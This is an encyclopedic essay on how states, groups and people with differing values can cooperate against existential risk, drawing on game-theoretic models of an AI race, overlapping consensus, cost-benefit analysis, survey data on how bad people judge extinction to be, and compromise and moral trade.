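# Cooperation on existential risk between actors with different values, and when they give up autonomy for safety

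## The basic problem: shared danger, different values

Cooperation on existential risk is joint action by people, companies or states to prevent human extinction or a comparable and permanent disaster. The parties need not agree on much else, and may follow different religions, live under different political systems and want different futures for humanity. *Moral cooperation*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the wider practice of groups with different moral views acting together for mutual benefit. Cooperation on existential risk is hard because protection from the largest dangers usually requires each party to give up some freedom to act, and each has reasons to let the others go first.

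### Existential risk and catastrophic war

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out. It could survive but stagnate permanently, for instance by never recovering from a collapse. It could develop advanced technology but use it badly, with no way to repair the damage. Or it could start well with that technology and ruin things later. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a factual question, but whether it has used its technology badly depends on one's values, as Bostrom acknowledged.

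*Democratising Risk*, a critical book chapter, argues that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's value system, and that researchers should study extinction separately from the question of what would be bad about it. This objection seems right where the aim is cooperation. Two governments that disagree about what a good future would contain can still sign a text about extinction or the collapse of civilisation, but a text about "humanity's potential" would raise that disagreement immediately.

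A catastrophic war is one that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not the survivors can rebuild. It need not be an existential catastrophe, though it could become one. The world has come close to such a war at least once. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis escalating to nuclear war were "1 in 3 to even". Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he saw a much larger one between 99 and 100 per cent, because all of future history depends on the last one per cent surviving. People on both sides of that question want to prevent the war, but they may differ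 over how much to give up to protect the last one per cent.

### Why protection is a public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. National defence is the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Protection from extinction fits the definition on a global scale. If one country pays to deflect an asteroid, it also saves all the countries that paid nothing.

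Such goods tend to be undersupplied. Bostrom points out that even a large nation captures only a small part of the value of the safety it produces, and future generations, who would gain the most, cannot pay for it. So each party has an incentive to leave the work to others, which is the free-rider problem. Nobody can opt out of a public good either, and this matters more when values differ. A government that would accept more risk in return for faster growth still has to accept the level of safety that others produce, and more cautious governments are exposed to the risks it takes.

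The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates goods that people produce by contributing resources from goods they produce by constraining themselves. Asteroid defence requires contributions, and any state with a space industry could supply it alone. Protection from dangerous technology mostly requires states to constrain themselves. The economist Scott Barrett classes such global public goods as "mutual restraint", meaning agreement on what states ought not to do. A rich state cannot provide them by paying for them alone. Bostrom warns that avoiding an arms race may require every state to join, since a single defector could undo the benefit for all.

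### Three ways to disagree

Suppose two states, A and B, can each build the same technology. It would make its first owner much stronger, but it might kill everyone if something went wrong. Their diplomats are discussing a ten-year halt.

Suppose both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100. A's leaders care about all future generations and think no benefit justifies that risk. B's leaders care mainly about people now alive, and the technology would cure many of them of fatal diseases within the decade. This is a value disagreement, a difference in what the two ultimately want. More research into the risk will not help, because they already agree on it. A has to offer B something B wants, or find a version of the halt that B can also support, such as one that exempts medical work.

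If both governments had A's values, but A's scientists estimated the chance at 1 in 10 and B's at 1 in 100,000, B would turn down the halt because it would see almost nothing to prevent. Evidence could settle this disagreement. A bargain is the wrong tool because B doesn't want to be paid to avoid a danger it thinks is imaginary, except as easy money. But B has reason to distrust A's evidence, since A would also call the technology deadly if it merely wanted to slow B down. A joint study might therefore achieve more than a better study by A.

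Finally, suppose the two governments share both values and estimates, but A is two years ahead. A wants to halt now, while it still has its lead, and B wants to halt once it has caught up. Both would prefer either halt to none, but they may get none because each holds out for its own version. As the encyclopedia's entry on free riding explains, Thomas Hobbes's theory of the state contains the same difficulty. Everyone in Hobbes's war of all against all would be safer under a sovereign, but some people would do better under one candidate than another, and fighting over the choice can leave them with no sovereign at all. Game theorists call this structure a battle of the sexes. To resolve it, the parties need a way to divide the gains, which neither evidence about the danger nor moral persuasion provides.

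Real negotiations mix all three, and the parties have reason to hide which one explains their position. A party can more easily claim to doubt the science than admit it wants to keep its lead.

### Autonomy and four degrees of giving it up

Autonomy is an actor's freedom to decide its own conduct. For a state, this is sovereignty in practice, such as deciding which weapons to build, whom to admit to its laboratories and when to go to war. A state that signs a treaty exercises its legal sovereignty and keeps it, but has less freedom to act afterwards. A company's autonomy covers what it researches, sells and keeps secret, and an individual's covers what to work on, publish and keep private. One actor's autonomy can come at the expense of another's. Bostrom suggests that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory, in which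 case governments could keep much of their own freedom by taking it from their citizens.

Actors also disagree about how much autonomy is worth. The forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes an early article in which Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk. A government that values self-rule for its own sake will give sovereignty more weight, even if it agrees about the size of the danger.

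An actor can give up autonomy to four different degrees. The mildest is unilateral restraint, in which A stops work on the technology and can resume at any time without asking anyone. With mutual limits, A accepts a restriction because B accepts one too. Each still judges for itself whether the other is complying, but resuming work means breaking a promise.

Delegation goes further, because A hands part of its judgement or defence to somebody else. An inspector gets the right to enter A's facilities and report what it finds, so A no longer controls what others know about it. A protector, such as a stronger ally, promises to defend A, and in return A forgoes weapons of its own and depends on that promise.

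When A and B merge into a common authority, they set up a body that makes the decision for both and can enforce it against either. A may then have no practical way to reverse the merger. The order is only rough, since a common authority with power over just one kind of laboratory could leave A freer than a demanding protector would.

The most complete form of merger is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. This definition doesn't settle whether survival requires a singleton. The term is broader than "world government", since a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship,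 a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

### Two states, two games

Whether A and B can keep even to mutual limits depends on what each gains by cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, presents a simple model of this problem. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a fast one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets the technology first. If they choose the same pace, their chances are equal; if only one hurries, that country is more likely to be first. If either hurries, both suffer a shared loss, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

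Suppose, purely for illustration, that in the case of A and B being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. A state that restrains itself while the other races has a one in four chance of being first. If both restrain themselves, each expects 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2). If only A races, A expects 8 (three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2) minus the shared cost, and B expects 4 minus the same cost. If both race, each expects 6 minus that cost.

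Let the shared cost be 1. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| Shared cost 1 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. The same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own) is that both race and get 5, although both could have had 6. Trust does not help, because A would do better to race even if it were certain that B would restrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that A can make this choice from its own payoffs, without knowing anything about B's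 preferences.

Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost 3 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint. It has two equilibria in which the states make definite choices: both restrain and get 6 each, or both race and get 3 each. In either case, a state that switched alone would do worse. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If that probability is *p*, restraint gives A an expected 1 + 5*p* and racing gives 3 + 2*p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds A is indifferent, which yields a third, unstable equilibrium where each side restrains with that probability. Two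 states that would both keep an agreement may therefore race anyway because they moderately doubt each other.

The race becomes an assurance game when the shared cost exceeds what a state gains by racing alone. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, that gain is (½ − *x*) times the gap between first and second prize, where *x* is the chance that the careful state wins. Here it is ¼ × 8, or 2. Sharing the benefits reduces this gain, so it can produce an assurance game even when the shared cost is lower. If A and B agreed that the winner would get 7 and the loser 5, the gain from racing would fall to ½, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough. Robert Jervis had similarly argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states in general are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others, lose little by being exploited, and expect each other to cooperate.

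Both tables leave out a great deal by assuming that the two states are identical, know each other's payoffs and choose only once. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists should model the enforcement of agreements instead. That is a good reason not to use the tables to predict what states will do. They are still useful for stating exactly what two parties disagree about, as in the argument over the race to build advanced AI.

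Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's forum post of 2026, shows that the answer depends on how likely doom is and how bad it would be compared with winning. Let a world where nobody builds be worth 0, winning safely *W* and doom −*D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner's AI brings doom. If the rival holds off, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which drops below 0 once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W*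 + *D*). Above that threshold, each side does better to hold off if the other does, so the race becomes an assurance game. The threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

Two states can agree on the chance of catastrophe, which is a question of fact, and still be in different games, because the ratio of *D* to *W* depends on their values. Suppose A scores the catastrophe at 30 and puts its chance at 1 in 10, which gives the shared expected loss of 3. B accepts the 1 in 10 but scores the catastrophe at only 10, so its expected loss is 1. (B's expected loss would also be 1 if it shared A's values but put the chance at 1 in 30.) B then races whatever A does. A would restrain itself if B did, but it can predict that B will race, so it races too and ends up with 3 instead of the 6 it would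 get from mutual restraint. A can still bargain by binding itself to make a concession whenever B restrains itself. If the concession is worth more than 1 to B and A loses less than 3 by making it, both do better than they would by racing.

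## Why different moral views can support the same protection, and where they part

States A and B do not need to bargain if B finds its own reason to accept the limit that A wants. Many protective measures work this way, since people who disagree about why survival matters can still want the same vaccines or the same rule about nuclear launches. Their agreement weakens when protection requires greater sacrifices, and when they start to ask what humanity should survive for.

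### Agreement without shared foundations

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold opposing religious and moral doctrines. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he answered that they could all affirm the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. Such a truce may end as soon as the balance of power shifts. An overlapping consensus should survive the shift, because each party has a moral reason to keep the terms even if it becomes stronger.

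Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a single constitutional democracy, and he drew its content from ideas already in that democracy's public culture. The United States and China share no such culture, and a ban on a dangerous weapon is not a theory of justice. The term therefore fits extinction risk only in a looser sense, in which parties support the same rule for different moral reasons. Rawls's point about stability still applies. If two governments limit a weapon only because neither is ahead, the one that pulls ahead will want to leave. If each also thinks it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, it will still have that reason to stay after one pulls ahead.

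The legal scholar Cass Sunstein started from courts, where judges who would never agree on a moral theory regularly agree on who should win a case. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the participants settle on a result and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper reasons open. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think they have obligations to nature itself, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope an obscure species will yield a medicine, but all of them can support the same law.

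People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about particular cases. They agree that murder is wrong and disagree about abortion. Legislators require "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to decide how wide it should be. Sunstein says that Rawls is mostly interested in this kind of agreement, while he himself is interested in agreement on particulars among people who disagree on abstractions.

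Parties can make both kinds of agreement about extinction risk. "Nobody may endanger humanity's survival" is an abstract principle that A and B could easily sign, but each could then accuse the other of breaking it. "No AI system may be part of the command system for nuclear weapons" is a particular rule that they can accept without a theory of why extinction is bad. The particular rule seems more useful to states that distrust each other, because it specifies what they must do. But it doesn't cover the next technology, so the parties have to negotiate a new rule each time.

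### What five outlooks imply about extinction and war

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of wellbeing in it, and they count possible future people as fully as living ones. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that at least 10^16 people could still live. If so, even a 1 in 100 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10^14 lives, and most of what is bad about extinction is the loss of the future. A war that leaves survivors is far less bad on this view, although it matters for its victims and because it could make a later collapse more likely. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. With a fixed budget,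 someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, and a war that killed 99 per cent of them would be nearly as terrible. This view therefore gives nuclear war a higher priority than total utilitarianism does. But it no longer supports protection once the burdens on living people outweigh the benefits to them.

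The earlier example of a ten-year halt, with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, shows how soon that can happen. B's leaders care mainly about people now alive, and if the halt removed the danger completely, it would save 80 million of them in expectation. But about 60 million people die every year, or 600 million in a decade. If the technology would have prevented more than about one in seven of those deaths, the halt would cause more deaths than it prevented, and B can refuse it even if it fully accepts the danger. A also counts the 10^14 future lives, and no medical benefit comes close to that.

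Rights-based views concern what people may do to one another. Killing people who have not consented violates their rights, and so, on most such views, does exposing them to a serious risk of death for one's own gain. But merely possible people have no right to be created, so if humanity died out because everyone alive freely chose to have no children, a rights theorist might not object. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp point to the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's related view that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

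These views usually permit a war of self-defence but forbid killing bystanders, and a large nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of them. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people in expectation, most of whom would have to be citizens of other countries. Shulman expects a smaller toll, though still in the billions. Rights also limit what a government may do to protect people. For example, it could not imprison innocent scientists to stop their research, even if this made extinction less likely.

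Religious views on existential risk vary widely. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that human life belongs to God and that people hold the Earth in trust, and both beliefs are reasons not to risk its destruction. The Christian just-war tradition forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and harm out of proportion to a war's purpose, which rules out almost any war that could kill a large share of humanity. But believers who expect God to decide when the world ends may doubt that humans could end it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, note that many apocalyptic traditions describe a temporary upheaval rather than a permanent end of humankind. Someone with such a faith might campaign against nuclear weapons but have no interest in ensuring that humanity survives for another million years.

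People with suffering-focused views give most weight to preventing suffering and little or none to creating additional happy people. They condemn a catastrophic war as strongly as anyone else does. They also condemn a painful extinction, but because of the pain, since they don't consider the absence of later generations a loss in itself.

All five outlooks give reasons to oppose a war that kills billions, and those reasons have little to do with the distant future. The outlooks differ much more on an extinction that hurts nobody. Preventing catastrophic war is therefore a safer basis for an agreement than the survival of the species as such.

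### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

A government may have reason to spend far more on protection than it does now, even if it takes no view about future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue this using the method American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for nuclear war, which combine to about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. On these estimates, an American alive today would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

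They propose a programme of protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, stronger nuclear inspection and diplomacy, and AI safety research. They project that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.

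The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million. This is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one life saved. At that value, the programme is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, the programme is worth $646 billion, still well above its cost. About 80 per cent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the programme is worth over 20 times its cost.

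Most of this depends on the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody can measure because such an event has never happened. They defend the figure by imagining a huge set of worlds that match what is known about this one, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even at about one in 1,600, or one in 1,300 if only Americans now alive count. A sceptic has to believe that the danger is far smaller than Ord thinks or that the programme would do almost nothing. The case for the pandemic measures needs fewer guesses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

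Longtermists, who give great weight to how the long-term future goes, could ask for much more. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice would be justified to reduce the risk even slightly. In Shulman and Thornley's examples, governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous work, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Funding all this would require raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and the arts, and a democratic government that tried it would lose most of its voters.

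Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting the voters' limit, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and the rest add less and less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of getting loose and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The total risk is 1 per cent. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but a second measure that halves the other chance then removes only a quarter of a point. Some goods, such as refuges for a few survivors, would still fail the test because they do little for people now alive. But many citizens will pay something for a moral cause, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists should try to increase that willingness by argument and commit themselves not to push governments beyond it. This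 commitment would also reassure voters who fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice them to the future.

The argument works best for protection that governments can buy. It also favours joint action, since a $1 trillion measure too expensive for one country can be worthwhile for a group that shares the cost. It gives much less support to restraint, because the $400 billion does not include what people lose when a useful technology is slowed down. Shulman and Thornley list delayed cures among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. The argument therefore does not answer B's objection to the ten-year halt, and many of the dangers that most need cooperation require this kind of restraint.

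### How bad people judge extinction to be

What voters accept depends partly on whether they see extinction as a special kind of disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison in a series of experiments. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. In the main studies, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. Those who chose the latter, between 80 and 100 per cent, counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

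The researchers varied the question at random. In one version they replaced humans with zebras, and in another they replaced death with sterility. In a third, they reminded participants that survivors could go on to have a long future. In a "utopia" version, they told participants that if humanity survived, it would eventually live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The study covered 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who had named the reduction of existential risk as their most important cause.

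| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit had guessed right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that focus, and both raised the share, although the effect of sterility in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance. The gap between 23 and 77 per cent in Britain matters for cooperation because some of the disagreement between longtermists and everyone else may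 concern what the future will be like, as well as what is valuable. But participants in the utopia version were told that the future would be wonderful, and someone who doubts that has no reason to change their answer.

Newer surveys found broad but limited support for prevention. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63 per cent agreed. The median respondent wanted to spend 11 per cent of global income on it. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Asking people about a danger on its own is evidently a poor way to learn what they would give up to prevent it.

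Respondents ranked preventing extinction low even though they believed extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of it happening this century at 5 per cent, and the median of 143 Chinese respondents was 15 per cent. They said the chance would have to reach 30 and 40 per cent respectively before preventing extinction became the top priority. The researchers then tried two ways to change people's minds. Asking first about a risk to a city of one million lowered the required chance from 20 to 9.5 per cent, and a short course taught participants to multiply probabilities by stakes. Neither changed how people ranked extinction against other causes. The online samples were modest, but the results support Shulman and Thornley's advice to ask voters for affordable protection rather than wait for them to become longtermists.

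### Views that may not favour survival

Some people don't think survival is worth protecting for its own sake. Downside-focused views prioritise preventing bad outcomes, above all severe suffering, over creating good ones. People who hold these views agree that extinction through war or plague would be horrible for its victims. But they think a surviving humanity might settle space, where its technology could multiply suffering far beyond what one planet can hold, for instance in digital minds whose pain nobody recognises. Because preventing extinction keeps that possibility open, they see it as a less promising goal than making the worst futures less likely, and perhaps a harmful one.

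How much this divides the consensus depends on the danger. A plague that killed everyone would also end the prospect of space settlement. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone and then spread through space, creating minds that suffer. Downside-focused people therefore have strong reasons of their own to support careful work on AI, though they also warn that an AI with almost the right values might produce more suffering than one with no interest in humans. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild with harsher values and more hostile governments, so preventing it can make sense even to someone indifferent to whether humanity lasts.

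A similar conclusion can follow from fairly ordinary intuitions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, considers the idea that value has a ceiling. On this view, a happy world of a hundred billion people might already be close to the best possible, while a hellish world would keep getting worse as it grew. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. If all their resources went into producing misery, the result would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good, so anyone who holds this view and gives that outcome more than a 1 in 10^22 chance must put a negative expected value on survival. The paper uses this result to argue against people who defend an exclusive focus on existential risk by appealing to such a ceiling.

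Downside-focused thinkers give two reasons not to work against human survival. First, they might be wrong about ethics, and extinction cannot be undone. Second, most other people badly want humanity to continue, so a small group that opposed them would lose allies it needs for its own aims. The group does better to accept extinction prevention as part of a compromise in which others help avert the worst futures. That would be a bargain between moral views, because the group would support extinction prevention only in return for that help. People who think permanent tyranny would be worse than death may also support it only as part of a bargain.

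### Disagreement about what to protect

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value because of whose values the definition contains. They trace the field's most influential approach to total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that forms of life beyond the present human one are worth exploring. They think few people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. By Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, which many people would find absurd.

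In reply, Ord defines humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, and suggests making humanity safe first and deciding what to do with the future afterwards, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without first judging some futures to be ruined. They seem right, because a stable dictatorship might keep everyone alive, and we would need a moral judgement to say that something had been lost. Cremer and Kemp do accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, but they note that a rare view can still be true.

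Longtermists have also begun to doubt that survival should come before everything else. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought tests it with a case in which terrorists could soon make a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make every later period 5 per cent less valuable, through more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still create the government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

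Bostrom argues in defence that any sufficiently good civilisation may approach the best possible one over time, in which case survival matters more than anything else. Forethought finds this implausible, since an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care about it. The numbers in the example are invented, and with a risk above 5 per cent the world government would be the better choice. But the example shows that a longtermist can have good reason to refuse some protection for the sake of autonomy. A longtermist who wants to shape future values and institutions, as the paper recommends, will also meet more opposition than one who only wants humanity to survive, because people disagree so much about which values those should be.

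### Agreement that may not last

Even the present level of agreement could be temporary. People with very different moral views now want health, wealth and freedom. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that they agree because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, not because they share a morality. A hedonist, who values pleasure, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure malaria. With much more advanced technology, each could create the kind of life they think best, and the hedonist's might be one of unvarying pleasure with hardly any preferences. Each might then see little value in the other's ideal.

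MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people currently have strong reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart the longer they walk.

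Forethought doubts that superintelligent advice and greater wealth would produce moral agreement, since people can start from different values, reflect in different ways, or ignore the advice. It still gives some weight to the arguments that both would reduce divergence. Many moral disputes are partly factual, such as a dispute over euthanasia between people who predict different effects on society, and superintelligent advisers could settle the facts and expose errors in reasoning. Richer people might also spend more on moral aims once they had everything they wanted for themselves.

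The argument is less damaging for extinction risk than it first appears, because it concerns what people would do with a secure future, and nearly all of them need humanity to survive first. Survival may be the last shared instrumental good to lose its appeal. But each group may come to care mainly about who controls the future. A group that expects to lose that contest, and sees almost no value in what the winner would build, has much less to lose from a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that groups will trade so that each gets most of what it wants, with one taking the Milky Way, for example, and another the remaining galaxies. A group with a guaranteed share of the future would again have a reason to protect it.

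## How actors with different values strike compromises

Two groups that want different futures can fight until one controls everything, or they can agree in advance how to divide control. An agreement can leave both better off even if neither cares about what the other wants. How much they gain depends on what each would do with a larger share and on how likely each is to win the fight.

### A certain share or a chance of everything

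Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner can impose its values on everything humanity can ever reach. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

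Suppose they agree instead that the welfarists may remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. The welfarists keep some members of every species and add robot animals and painless simulations. The ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

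Compromise generally depends on diminishing returns to control. A side that satisfies its most important concerns first gets more than half the value of victory from half the control. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 when the welfarists get *w*, so if the welfarists get 60, the ecologists get 64. A side with constant returns values half of everything exactly half as much as the whole, so it gains nothing by accepting an even split instead of an even chance of winning everything. Two such sides can still trade if they need different things, for example if one wants planets for their metal and the other wants stars for their energy.

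An agent with increasing returns to resources prefers an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. Suppose it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and *M* is all the matter within reach. Total victory is worth *M*², so an even chance of it is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. The agent would need about 71 per cent of the matter to prefer a division, since 0.71² is roughly a half. Two such agents can't both have 71 per cent, so they fight. But a rival who valued a share at its square root would accept anything above 25 per cent, which leaves room for a deal. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare, though a movement convinced that its project works only if the whole world joins would be one.

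These calculations leave out the chance that the fight kills everyone. If that chance is 20 per cent, and extinction is no worse than defeat, the ecologists and welfarists each expect 40 from fighting, so they will accept compromises they would otherwise refuse. Even two agents with the quadratic payoff would take equal halves once the chance of mutual destruction passed 50 per cent, or at a lower chance if they thought extinction worse than losing.

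### How power sets the split

The least each side will accept depends on its chance of winning a fight. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they expect 80 from fighting and the welfarists expect 20. On the same curve, both sides gain from any deal that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 45. Tomasik picks one using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The welfarists end up with about 34 and the ecologists with about 88, gains of 14 and 8.

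An equal outcome would give each side about 62, which the ecologists would refuse because they expect 80 from the fight. Most people think everyone deserves an equal say, and Tomasik concedes that bargains weighted by power violate this, but sees no way to avoid it. Animals and future generations have no power, so their interests count only as far as somebody in the negotiation cares about them. Weighting by power also gives each side a reason to become stronger before it negotiates. For two states, that could mean running the race that the bargain was supposed to prevent.

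Timing matters for the same reason. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions. Waiting is also risky, however. The internet company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later it was worth less than that. A weak party can also improve its terms by being useful to the stronger one. Suppose one faction wants as many paperclips as possible, and a faction half as strong wants staples. If they divide resources by power, the staple faction gets a third. If it can design staples that hold paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third, and both factions gain.

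### Moral trade and the trust it needs

People with different values can also trade when nobody is fighting for control. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If two charities swap a car for a website, that does not count, because they would make the same swap if they agreed about morality.

His main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul's small sacrifice moves several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest price.

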